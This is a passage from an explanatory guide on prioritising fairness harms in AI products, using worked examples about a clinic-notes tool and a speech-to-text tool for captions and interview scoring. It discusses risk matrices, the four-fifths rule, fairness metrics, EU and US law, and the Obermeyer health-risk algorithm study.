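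The weight for a drug error is an average, so it also depends on how many patients are badly harmed. Many who take one wrong dose will come to no lasting harm. Suppose that five of the 100 suffer a permanent injury and the other 95 have a bad week, which the team weights at 10 each. The 95 contribute 950 points, so the drug errors come first only if the five injuries contribute more than 199,050, or more than 39,810 each. The team is now comparing one permanent injury with almost 40,000 corrections, and people who were sure about the earlier comparison may hesitate over this one.

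### Total harm or the worst-off first

The case for adding up total harm is that everyone counts equally, so harming more people is worse. Many small harms can also amount to a large one. If doctors spend three minutes on each correction, 200,000 corrections take 10,000 hours, enough for 60,000 ten-minute appointments. A team that dismisses the corrections as an inconvenience overlooks those lost appointments, some of which may have been for seriously ill patients.

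Totals also help a team decide when to stop working on the worst harm. Under a strict rule of helping the worst-off first, preventing one more drug error always matters more than preventing any number of corrections. The team could spend its whole budget cutting drug errors from 100 to 90, then to 85, and never reach the second item on the list.

The main objection to totals is that nobody experiences them. No patient loses 10,000 hours. Each loses three minutes, while a few others may lose their health. If an injured patient asked why the company had worked on the corrections first, it could not point to anyone who would otherwise have suffered a comparable loss. (The patients who missed an appointment might be an exception, but then the team should list that harm separately and estimate it.)

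A total also doesn't show who bears the harm, which a fairness review is supposed to examine. Twenty thousand points could represent 20,000 patients with one small problem each or 200 patients with a grave one. Those 200 could come from every part of the population or from a group that already gets worse care.

Even a team that cares only about total harm has some reason to start with harms it cannot undo, such as kidney damage. If it leaves a demeaning name until next year, it can still undo part of the harm by correcting the name and apologising.

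One compromise is to still add up the harms but give extra weight to those that leave someone very badly off, an approach philosophers call prioritarianism. This makes the choice explicit, but the team still has to choose the weight, and the example shows how much the ranking depends on it. Another compromise is to sort the harms into tiers. Harms that are both grave and irreversible go in the top tier however few people they affect, and the team adds up points only to rank harms within a tier.

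Tiers seem the better choice for most review teams, because people agree more easily that an injury is grave than that it is as bad as 2,000 corrections. However, a harm that falls just short of a tier will rank below one that just qualifies, even if it affects a thousand times as many people. A team that uses tiers should look closely at any harm near the line between them.

Neither method should let the company subtract the product's benefits from its harms. Under the United Nations principles, a company's good works do not offset its failure to respect people's rights elsewhere. Clinics may buy the tool because it saves doctors time overall, which is a good reason to build it, but time saved for patients with accent A does not help a patient with accent B who took the wrong drug.

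### Faults of risk matrices

Many organisations avoid explicit weights by using a risk matrix, a table with levels of frequency along one side and levels of severity along the other. Each cell gives a priority. Teams often number the levels and multiply the two numbers to get a score.

The problem is that the numbers show only the order of the levels, not how far apart they are. Suppose the clinic team rates severity and reach as low, medium or high, where low reach means fewer than 1,000 patients and high reach means more than 100,000. The table below shows the scores with the levels numbered 1, 2 and 3, and then with "high" changed to 5 on one scale at a time.

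| Harm | Reach | Severity | Both scales 1, 2, 3 | Severity 1, 2, 5 | Reach 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra corrections | High | Low | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Demeaning names | Medium | Medium | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Missed drug errors | Low | High | 3 | 5 | 3 |

With the usual numbering, the demeaning names rank first, which they did under neither of the earlier rules, and the other two harms tie. Renumbering the severity levels moves the drug errors to first place, and renumbering the reach levels moves the corrections there. Any of the three harms can therefore rank first, and the team has no reason in the data to prefer one numbering, because each keeps the levels in the right order.

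*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical matrix can compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards correctly and unambiguously, in some cases fewer than 10%. One reason is that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating. In the clinic team's matrix, a grave harm to ten patients and a grave harm to 900 fall in the same cell.

A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the team counts weights from 5 to 50 as medium severity. A harm with a weight of 49 that affects 900 patients has 44,100 points and a matrix score of 2. A harm with a weight of 6 that affects 1,100 patients has 6,600 points, but its matrix score is 4. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of a similar reversal, in which a matrix from a US military standard misranks two fuel-leak hazards, and recommends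 properly quantitative methods instead.

Cox found that matrices do worst when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare harms tend to be severe. They can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Product reviews often have this pattern because faults that are both common and severe tend to be found early, which leaves many small harms and a few large ones, as in the clinic.

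Some matrices also count frequency twice. If a team scores likelihood and then counts the number of people affected as part of severity, a rare harm scores lower both for being rare and for affecting few people. When the number of uses is known, a harm's likelihood largely determines how many people it affects.

Replacing the matrix with points removes some of these problems but can give a false impression of precision. Suppose the estimate of 100 missed drug errors comes from a test of 4,000 consultations in which two occurred. The true figure could plausibly be from about 12 to 360 patients a year, or 1,200 to 36,000 points at a weight of 100. The drug errors would still come last, but the weight at which they would overtake the corrections could be as low as about 550 or as high as 16,500. Giving the threshold as 2,000 without this range would overstate how much the team knows.

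Cox recommended using matrices with caution and clearly explaining the judgements behind them. A team can still use a matrix to start a discussion or spot a type of harm it has overlooked, but it should not decide how to spend its money by multiplying two labels.

### How far raters disagree, and who should rate

Every rule so far relies on someone judging severity, and people judge it differently. Cox noted that two users of a matrix can give the same risk opposite ratings. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites two further cases. Curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, often gave the same incident different severity ratings because they had incomplete information. In another study, crowdworkers disagreed about whether nearly identical tweets were hate speech or merely offensive.

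*AI Harmonics* avoids this problem by asking only for an order of severity. People may agree that a financial loss is worse than a minor inconvenience and less bad than a bodily injury, even if they could never agree on how much worse. Vei and colleagues tried the method on 816 expert annotations of real incidents, each recording the kind of harm and the group that suffered it. They ranked nine groups by how severe they considered harm to each group, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top, and stressed that the order was only an illustration. They then gave each type of harm a score between 0 and 1 based on which groups it tended to affect.

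The researchers define the score as the area under a curve. For $M$ groups, it works out as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar{r} - \tfrac{1}{2}}{M}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average rank of the groups harmed. Political and economic harms scored 0.85, an average rank of about 8 out of 9, while financial and business harms scored 0.51, an average rank of about 5. But an average treats the step from the first group to the second as equal to the step from the eighth to the ninth. The method therefore brings back the assumption about distances that it was meant to avoid.

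The order of the groups also matters a great deal. When the researchers randomly swapped up to five pairs of neighbouring groups, the ranking of harm types hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.97. They then looked for the orders that would give each type its highest and lowest scores. Political and economic harms could score from 0.13 to 0.86. So a few small disagreements about the order barely affect the ranking, but a dispute about whose suffering matters most could change it substantially. A company is likely to have that kind of dispute with the people its product harms.

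A more basic problem for a product team is that the main version of the method judges severity by who is harmed, not by what happens to them. In the clinic, all three harms fall on patients, so they would get the same score. The team could rank the harms or incidents directly, which the method also permits, but then the score would add little to that ranking. The useful part is the advice to ask raters for a ranking before asking them for numbers.

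Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a much larger exercise in late 2025, surveying 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which people give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

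The results are little help in deciding which fault in a product to tackle first, because the experts were judging harm to the whole of society over five years. On their scale, "catastrophic" meant outcomes such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The next level down, "severe", covered up to a million deaths, and the level below that covered up to 99 casualties. If all 100 patients in the clinic example were harmed, that would be at the very bottom of "severe", the same level as a disaster thousands of times larger, so a team could not use such a scale to distinguish between the harms on its own list.

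The study's experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the extreme outcomes, even after reading one another's reasons. The researchers concede that the anchors for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, because a million deaths and the collapse of democracy worldwide need not be equally bad. The ranking also depended on the question. Overreliance on AI came 20th of 24 by severity, but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that most concerned them. The researchers did not ask whether any remedy works, so even a perfect severity ranking would not show where effort does the most good.

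A review team can use the same procedure without adopting the results. Raters first rate alone and write down their reasons, then read the others' anonymous reasons and rate again. Saeri and colleagues also had each expert spread 100 points across the severity levels instead of picking one. A pharmacist rating the missed drug errors might put 95 points on temporary harm and 5 on permanent injury. This breakdown gives the team much more information than a single score, and the earlier calculation needs it.

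Who rates the harms matters as much as the procedure. Truong and colleagues note that affected groups may judge severity differently from outside observers, and the United Nations guide advises companies to talk to the people at risk where possible. The Delphi study's panel judged the public and the users of AI to be the most vulnerable to its risks, but the panel itself was made up of specialists. For clinic notes, pharmacists and doctors can explain what a wrong dose does, while patients whose names the tool has turned into insults can better describe what that is like. Engineers can estimate how often each fault occurs but have no special knowledge of how bad it is.

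When raters disagree, the team should keep the range of weights rather than average them. Suppose the engineers give a demeaning name a weight of 5 and the patients give it 50. The names then score 25,000 points with the engineers' weight and 250,000 with the patients', which would rank them ahead of the corrections. The average weight of 27.5 gives 137,500 points and ranks the names second, which hides the patients' disagreement.

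### A ranking procedure

The team should first set the conditions under which it will not release the product. NIST recommends safely stopping development and deployment if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or there is a risk of catastrophe, and resuming only when the organisation can manage the risk. It lets the organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, within the law and industry rules. Truong and colleagues also call for setting thresholds for each context, beyond which a harm can rule out deployment.

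For clinic notes, the condition might be a maximum rate of missed drug errors, which doctors and pharmacists help to set before anyone sees the test results. The team must also be able to check whether the product meets it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 consultations with no missed errors, and the test would have to include doctors reading the notes as they normally do. If the product fails the condition, the release has to wait, and the team doesn't need to rank the harms to decide that.

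If no stop condition applies, the team writes one line for each harm: who suffers it, how many people a year, what happens to each of them, and whether it can be undone. Grave and irreversible harms go in the top tier, including those the team has good reason to expect but did not see in testing. Within each tier, the team ranks harms by how many people they affect and how serious they are, and marks any that fall mostly on one group. Somebody outside the product team should check the tiers, because NIST warns that people can game or oversimplify measures of risk, and a manager with a launch date to meet has an interest in calling an injury reversible.

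The team then checks whether the order changes under other weights. The quickest way is to calculate the weight at which two harms would swap places and see whether it falls within any rater's range. The team should also vary the estimated number of people affected, across the range consistent with the test results. If the order stays the same throughout, the team can stop debating the exact weights. If it changes, the reviewers should see both orders and the judgement that decides between them.

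In the clinic example, the missed drug errors go in the top tier and stay first whatever weight a correction has. Moving them would require arguing that they are not grave or not irreversible, which is hard given the pharmacists' five points for permanent injury. Second place is less certain because the demeaning names overtake the corrections at a weight of 40 (5,000 × 40 = 200,000), which is within the raters' range of 5 to 50. The team can start on the drug errors at once while it asks more misnamed patients how much the insult mattered to them.

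## How the same fault ranks differently in different uses

The clinic team ranked different faults within one use, but a company that sells one product for several uses also has to rank the same fault across those uses. Suppose the hypothetical speech-to-text tool has the same word error rates in every use, 8% for accent A and 16% for accent B. Most people would find that gap a nuisance in meeting captions, but in interview scoring it could keep someone from getting a job.

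### What makes a use more serious

Microsoft has its teams begin each impact assessment with an intended use, because a system's effect on people depends on how it is used. Six features of a use account for most of the difference in how a fault ranks: the stakes, who bears the error, whether those people chose the product, how vulnerable they are, whether anyone can correct the error, and how many decisions depend on one system.

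The stakes of a use usually matter most in ranking a fault. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making*, a chart from an American think tank, groups harms into lost opportunities, lost money, social harms such as stereotyping, and loss of liberty or life. The last group includes two examples of computer vision that works less well on darker skin, one where it misses skin cancers and one where it misses pedestrians. In a photo album, the same weakness might only put a picture in the wrong folder.

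Someone who buys a bad dictation app is affected by its errors and can stop using it, but in hiring, the errors affect a job candidate and the recruiter chooses the tool. The recruiter may never learn of the errors, because a score based on a garbled transcript looks like any other score. Recruiters' complaints are therefore a poor guide to how much harm the tool does.

An error does less damage if somebody can correct it in time. That person has to see the output, know what it should have been and have the authority to change the result. In a meeting, the speaker can often do all three, but in a scored interview neither the candidate nor the recruiter can.

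The same error also harms some people more than others. An unfair rejection does little harm to a candidate with three other offers, but it may force a candidate whose visa depends on finding work to leave the country.

A fault is more serious when more decisions depend on the same system, because the same error can reject a person everywhere they apply. Suppose a candidate with accent B applies to five employers, each of which passes 35% of such candidates. If the five judge independently, the chance of failing everywhere is $0.65^5$, or about 12%. If all five use the same tool and it always gives the candidate the same result, the chance is 65%. Each employer's pass rate is the same in both cases, so no employer could detect the problem from its own records.

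The table applies these features to the speech-to-text tool.

| Feature | Captions for a hearing colleague | Captions for a deaf colleague | Interview scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | A moment's confusion | Taking part in the meeting | A job |
| Who bears the error | The reader, and the speaker it misquotes | The reader, and the speaker it misquotes | The candidate |
| Whether they chose the product | They can ignore it | They may have no alternative | No, the employer chose it |
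| Whether anyone can correct the error | Yes, by listening or asking | Only if a hearing person notices it | Rarely |
| How vulnerable they are | Usually not very | Highly dependent on the captions | Varies, and is greatest for people with few other options |
| What depends on the one system | Very little | Every meeting at that workplace | Every application to an employer that uses it |

Adding up marks for each row would bring back the problems of a risk matrix. The table is more useful for finding the one or two features that change the decision. For the deaf colleague, the important difference is that they have no other source of the same information.

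### Captions: a nuisance or a loss of access

At 150 words a minute, the captions contain about 12 wrong words a minute for a speaker with accent A and 24 for a speaker with accent B. If errors were independent, 43% of ten-word sentences would be free of errors for accent A ($0.92^{10}$) and 17% for accent B ($0.84^{10}$). Real errors tend to cluster, so the actual percentages would be higher, but the gap would still be easy to notice.

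Hearing colleagues lose little, because they can listen to the speaker and use the captions as a backup. For a deaf colleague who relies on the captions, about five in every six sentences from a speaker with accent B contain errors. The colleague may miss a decision, or stay silent because the discussion has moved on before they can work out what was said.

The usual test could miss this harm because it compares speakers by accent, while the people worst affected are deaf people reading the captions. The word error rate also counts a missing "the" the same as a missing "not". The team should treat captions for access as a separate intended use and test them by having deaf people read the captions of a recorded meeting and say what was decided. An average satisfaction score isn't enough, because deaf readers may be too few to change it much.

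### Interview scoring: the cost in jobs

Suppose an employer uses the tool's transcripts to score 1,000 applicants. It passes 400 of the 800 applicants with accent A and 70 of the 200 with accent B.

$$\frac{400}{800} = 50\% \qquad \frac{70}{200} = 35\% \qquad \frac{35\%}{50\%} = 0.70$$

If applicants with accent B had passed at accent A's rate, 100 of them would have passed, so the 15-point gap accounts for 30 rejections. The 95% margin of error on the gap is about 7.5 points, which gives a range of roughly 15 to 45 rejections. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

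These figures don't show that bad transcripts caused the gap. To find out, the team can have people correct the transcripts and then run the scoring program again. If 94 applicants with accent B then passed and accent A's results stayed the same, transcription errors would account for 24 of the 30-applicant gap. The other six would need a different explanation, such as a scoring program that rewards certain turns of phrase.

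### The four-fifths rule

In the United States, employers commonly check such results against the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. If the selection rate for a racial, ethnic or sex group is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact. The 0.8 ratio that many fairness practitioners accept comes from this rule.

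The interview tool's ratio of 0.70 is below the rule's threshold. Strictly, the rule doesn't cover accent, so the employer would have to recalculate the rates by race, ethnicity and sex. A gap between two accents could largely disappear in that calculation if each ethnic group included speakers of both.

The rule is a crude screen, and the Guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. If each group has ten applicants and five pass in one and three in the other, the ratio is 0.6, but one more pass in the second group would raise it to 0.8. If 50% of 8,000 applicants pass in one group and 42% of 2,000 in the other, the ratio is 0.84, which meets the rule. Yet that difference is far too large to be due to chance, and 160 more people in the smaller group would have passed at the larger group's rate.

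The ratio also depends on which outcome the employer counts. If 99% of one group and 96% of another pass a safety test, the ratio of pass rates is 0.97, but the second group fails four times as often.

Meeting the rule also does not mean that the employer has solved the problem. If ten more applicants with accent B passed, their rate would rise to 40% and the ratio to exactly 0.8, but 20 of the 30 missing passes would still be missing. The employer could also reach 0.8 by failing another 50 applicants with accent A, but this levelling down would help nobody. A review team can use the rule to decide when to investigate, but should choose its own release criteria for the particular use.

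### Which measure fits which use

Comparing pass rates between groups is a natural fairness test in hiring, but it would be a strange one for a cancer scan, because the groups may have different rates of disease. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) matches common fairness measures to the uses that could justify them. The table below adapts part of its list.

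| Measure | What should be equal across groups | Example of a use | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people selected | Hiring, loans, access to education | Not being selected |
| Equal opportunity | The share of true cases found | Screening for cancer | A missed illness |
| False positive error rate balance | The share of true noes wrongly marked yes | Identifying people the police are looking for | Wrongful suspicion |
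| Equalized odds | Both kinds of error rate | Choosing patients for risky surgery | A missed illness or needless surgery |
| Overall accuracy equality | The share of all answers that are right | Handing out left- or right-handed scissors | The wrong scissors |

Most of these matches depend on whether people agree on the right answer, which the researchers call the ground truth, and on which error does more harm. A biopsy can usually settle whether a patient had cancer, and a missed cancer is generally worse than an unnecessary follow-up, so the share of cancers found matters most. Overall accuracy would be misleading here because, if fewer than 1% of people have the disease, a program that always answers "no cancer" is more than 99% accurate but finds no cancers.

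Hiring may have no trustworthy ground truth, because an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, and past managers' ratings may reflect prejudice. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore apply demographic parity to hiring, though that choice is open to dispute. Suppose the employer's own records rate 50% of applicants with accent A and 35% of those with accent B as suitable, and the tool passes exactly those people. The tool satisfies equal opportunity but fails demographic parity. Its fairness depends on whether the records are right. If they came from interviewers who also struggled to understand accent B, they contain the same fault as the tool.

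When the speech-to-text tool is used to score candidates, the team can check transcripts against what the candidates said and compare word error rates across groups. The team should also compare pass rates, because there is no correct score to check the tool's scores against.

Two measures of the same kind of error can give different results. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast the share of prisoners who are innocent with the share of innocent people who are in prison. Imagine two groups, each with 10,000 innocent people. The first has 100 prisoners, 20 of them innocent, and the second has 400 prisoners, 80 of them innocent. In both groups, 20% of prisoners are innocent, so the first measure shows no gap. But an innocent person in the second group is four times as likely to be in prison (0.8% against 0.2%). The share of innocent people who are in prison better describes the risk to an ordinary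 member of the public.

### When equal treatment is the wrong test

All these measures test for some kind of equality, but in some uses a fair system has to treat groups differently. If a deaf employee asks for a human captioner, which hearing colleagues don't get, it would be unfair to refuse because everyone must have the same service.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* tests whether language models can tell these cases apart, using eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer treats two groups differently, and in the other half it treats them alike. One question concerns a shop that bans headwear. Under US law, the shop may have to make a religious exception for a hijab, but it can refuse a baseball cap.

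Each model gets two scores. Let $A$ be the number of times the model correctly picks out one group, and $W$ the number of times it picks one out when it should have treated both alike.

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{\text{questions that call for a difference}}$$

$$\text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A + W}$$

A model that gets 600 of the 1,000 "different" questions right and wrongly picks out a group in 200 of the others scores 0.6 and 0.75. Random guessing would score about a third on each.

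The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on existing fairness benchmarks scored at least 0.95 on them but rarely reached 0.75 on the new tests. A model that ignored group differences altogether could pass 32 of the 37 existing benchmarks that the researchers reviewed.

When the researchers tried four instructions to be unbiased on three of the larger models, difference awareness fell in nearly every comparison. Some models reversed correct answers to factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer, once instructed to be unbiased, that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences made the models draw distinctions where they shouldn't. An instruction that suits a hiring tool can therefore make a tool that answers questions about employment law worse.

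*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers another explanation, that models may be able to recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. Its method has the model first work out which group differences matter in the situation, then decide. Across four benchmarks and ten models, this did significantly better than asking for the answer in one step. The result makes the weakness look more fixable, but the developer still has to decide which differences ought to matter in a given use.

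A candidate's accent should not affect their interview score. Testers should still take accent into account, because a scoring tool that already works well for accent A needs more test recordings of accent B.

### Which stereotypes harm whom

Even within one use, errors that are equally frequent can do unequal harm. Wang, Bai and colleagues studied photo searches that return the wrong pictures, such as a search for "oven" that returns pictures of women with no oven, in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (2024). They first asked 80 people in the United States whether each of 80 everyday objects was stereotypically linked to men or women. More than half of those asked about an object said yes for only 13 objects, including handbags and trucks. Nobody said yes for 18, including keyboards, which earlier research had treated as evidence of a stereotype.

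The researchers then showed 600 people a page of search results with one kind of error: ovens wrongly found in pictures of women, ovens wrongly found in pictures of men, or bowls wrongly found in pictures of women. They found no statistically significant differences in participants' beliefs about women, their attitudes or the way they labelled pictures afterwards. A study of a single brief exposure can't rule out effects that build up over years.

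The errors did upset people. In a further study, 100 participants rated from 0 to 9 how personally harmful they found different errors. Women rated errors that fitted a stereotype about 1.1 points more harmful than neutral ones, while men showed no clear difference. A study of 300 people found a small effect among men too, and also found that men rated errors that went against a stereotype slightly more harmful than errors that fitted one. The reaction was strongest for things people wear, such as lipstick wrongly found in a picture of a man.

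Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the men's reactions may come from anxiety about masculinity or hostility towards transgender people, and that designers should give such reactions less weight. They didn't measure those motives directly, so this explanation is an interpretation. A review team that discounts one group's reported distress should write down its reason and expect a challenge.

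In a photo album, the evidence suggests hurt feelings more than lost opportunities. A similar association can do more damage in other products. Suppose a language model makes the engineer a man in 90 of every 100 stories it writes about an engineer. Nobody loses a job as a result, and a user can ask for a female engineer. The harm is representational and comes mostly from repetition, so it matters more in a reading app for schools than in a tool for novelists.

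Suppose an employer has the same model screen CVs for engineering jobs, and it shortlists 20% of men and 18% of women with equivalent CVs. The ratio is 0.9, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but 20 of every 1,000 women miss an interview because of their gender. The size of a gap is a poor way to compare harms across uses, and most review teams should rank this 2-point gap above the 80-point gap between male and female engineers in the stories.

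The remedies also differ. For creative writing, *Fairness through Difference Awareness* recommends designing around the user's choices. It gives the example of a translation tool that offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender. A CV screener's result should stay the same when only the apparent gender changes, because the screener can't offer two answers and let the applicant pick.

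The team also has to test the screening separately, because Lum and colleagues found that bias in one writing task was a poor predictor of bias in another.

### How the law classifies uses

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" uses heavily, requires transparency for others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The listed uses include analysing CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Annex III also lists evaluating job candidates, so interview scoring is high-risk, but it does not list captioning ordinary meetings. A tool for clinic notes could be high-risk as part of a regulated product if the law treats it as a medical device.

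The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules for uses listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The EU delayed the rules partly because the bodies writing the technical standards missed two deadlines. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

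A legal class is a minimum, and a review team may need to go further. The EU's list covers interview scoring because the stakes are high, but it doesn't cover meeting captions that exclude a deaf employee. The delay also means the new rules won't protect candidates whom employers score before December 2027, although the EU's existing equality law still does.

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking rule that hits one group harder, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Parsons Behle (2026), a law firm, gives the example of requiring employees to lift 100 pounds. The rule may exclude more women than men, and it is lawful only if the business needs it. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to the 1971 Supreme Court decision *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Congress wrote the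 doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, in 1991.

Federal policy has since turned against the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the way the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets the doctrine is unconstitutional, including in the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

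The EEOC then moved to withdraw the Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though the National Law Review noted that the EEOC had not yet issued a final rule. The withdrawal would not bind other agencies that use the Guidelines.

Employers can still face claims over unequal outcomes. The Justice Department's legal opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end claims by private individuals or under state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The main change is that federal agencies are unlikely to bring these cases themselves.

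State laws treat unintended discrimination differently. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in hiring if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, and requires them to disclose its use. California's rules, which took effect in October 2025, also cover unintended effects, and make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence. By contrast, a Texas law on AI systems from January 2026 provides that a disparate impact isn't enough by itself to show an intent to discriminate.

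New York City requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. The employer has to publish selection rates and ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, but the city sets no minimum ratio. An audit of the hypothetical interview tool could meet these requirements without mentioning accent.

### Whether unequal outcomes are enough

The Office of Legal Counsel's central objection is that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes. According to *DOJ*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, the office would use unequal effects as "an evidentiary mechanism to smoke out intentional discrimination". On this view, a gap can raise suspicion but doesn't by itself make an employer liable. The office also argues that fear of liability pushes employers to consider race to avoid gaps in their results, which is itself discrimination. A gap can also have causes that an employer doesn't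 control, such as unequal schooling.

The strongest reason for looking at outcomes is that software faults often involve no bad intention. Nobody designed the speech-to-text tool to mistranscribe accent B, so a search for motives would find nothing while the tool kept rejecting people. Each candidate sees only one rejection, so the fault shows up only when someone counts the results by group.

That depends on somebody keeping the figures. In July 2026 the EEOC voted to scrap annual reports on the demographic make-up of employers' workforces. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reported that tens of thousands of private employers had to file them under a requirement dating back 60 years. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, urged the public to defend the reports before the comment period closed. The reports cover workforces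 rather than applicants, so they would not reveal the fault in the interview tool, but the argument in Morrissette's title also applies to the tool's maker, which can deny a fault it hasn't measured.

The two sides disagree less about the hypothetical tool than you would expect from their principles. The scoring program judges candidates with accent A mostly on what they said, but judges candidates with accent B partly on words they never said. That is unequal treatment as well as an unequal outcome. Better transcription would remove the unequal treatment without the employer hiring anyone because of their group, so an opponent of disparate-impact liability could also support that fix.

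Setting a lower pass mark for accent B, by contrast, may be illegal. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from using different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and accent is often closely tied to national origin. Opponents of judging fairness by outcomes fear this kind of adjustment.

The dispute is over the six passes still missing after people have corrected the transcripts. Under disparate-impact law as Congress wrote it, if applicants show that the scoring has a disparate impact, the employer must show that the scoring is related to the job and necessary for the business. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, the employer would have little to justify unless the gap suggested that it intended to discriminate. Whichever reading prevails, a review team can ask whether the score predicts good work. If the program gives marks for long answers and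 the job is repairing lifts, the team has a reason to change the scoring whatever the ratio is.

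## Fixing the fault

A gap between groups can have several causes, and a fix aimed at the wrong one may not help, or may create a new gap elsewhere.

### Where to make the change

| Place | What the team changes | A fault it could fix |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the model predicts | A model predicts spending when the hospital wants to know who is ill |
| Data | Which examples the model learns from, and how much each one counts | The training recordings contain too little of one accent |
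| Training | The goal of training, such as accuracy with a limit on the gap | The most accurate model overall does badly for a small group |
| Decision threshold | The score at which the system answers yes | One group's scores run too low |
| Instructions | The written directions that go to a language model with each request | A chatbot makes every engineer in its stories a man |
| Internal representations | The numbers inside a model that encode a trait such as gender | Hiring decisions still depend on gender despite instructions |
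| Interface | What users see, enter and choose | Captions misspell names that the organiser could have typed in beforehand |

The Fairlearn toolkit that Weerts and colleagues describe has methods for three of these places. One transforms the data before training to remove any linear correlation between the inputs and a trait such as gender. Another trains the model to be as accurate as possible within a limit, such as a maximum difference in false negative rates between groups. A third leaves the trained model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold. Separate thresholds are easy to add to a finished product, but the system has to know each person's group, and US law bars different cut-off scores by race or sex in hiring.

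Most of these methods take the recorded outcomes as correct. They can help a model match the records equally well for every group, but they can't reveal that the records are wrong.

### Finding the cause

A good way to find the cause is to replace one part of the system at a time and measure the gap again. For instance, correcting the interview transcripts by hand separated the rejections caused by transcription errors from those caused by the scoring program.

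The makers of the hypothetical speech-to-text tool could do the same for transcription by asking speakers of each accent to read one script into the same microphone. If the gap falls from 8 points to 6, about 2 points came from the equipment or from what people were saying. The team could then train trial versions with 50, 100 and 200 hours of accent B. If the error rate falls at each step, a shortage of recordings is a likely cause, and the team can roughly estimate how many more hours the tool needs. If the rate barely moves, the team should look for another cause before it pays for more recordings. Perhaps the people who typed the training transcripts misheard accent B.

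### Predicting cost instead of need

US health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scoring algorithms, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider the others above the 55th percentile.

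At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. The researchers simulated a programme without this gap by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the top group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulated rise measures the harm the bias did, and no actual fix achieved it.

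The algorithm didn't use race. The researchers found the cause by comparing its scores with two outcomes, cost and illness. The scores predicted the following year's costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, for example, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But the scores were a poor guide to illness, because the makers had trained the algorithm to predict cost. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a more accurate prediction of cost would have been just as unfair. The researchers point to barriers to getting care, distrust and discrimination as possible reasons for the lower costs.

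The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
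| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients accounted for less of the total spending and more of the total illness, which is better if the programme exists to help sick people.

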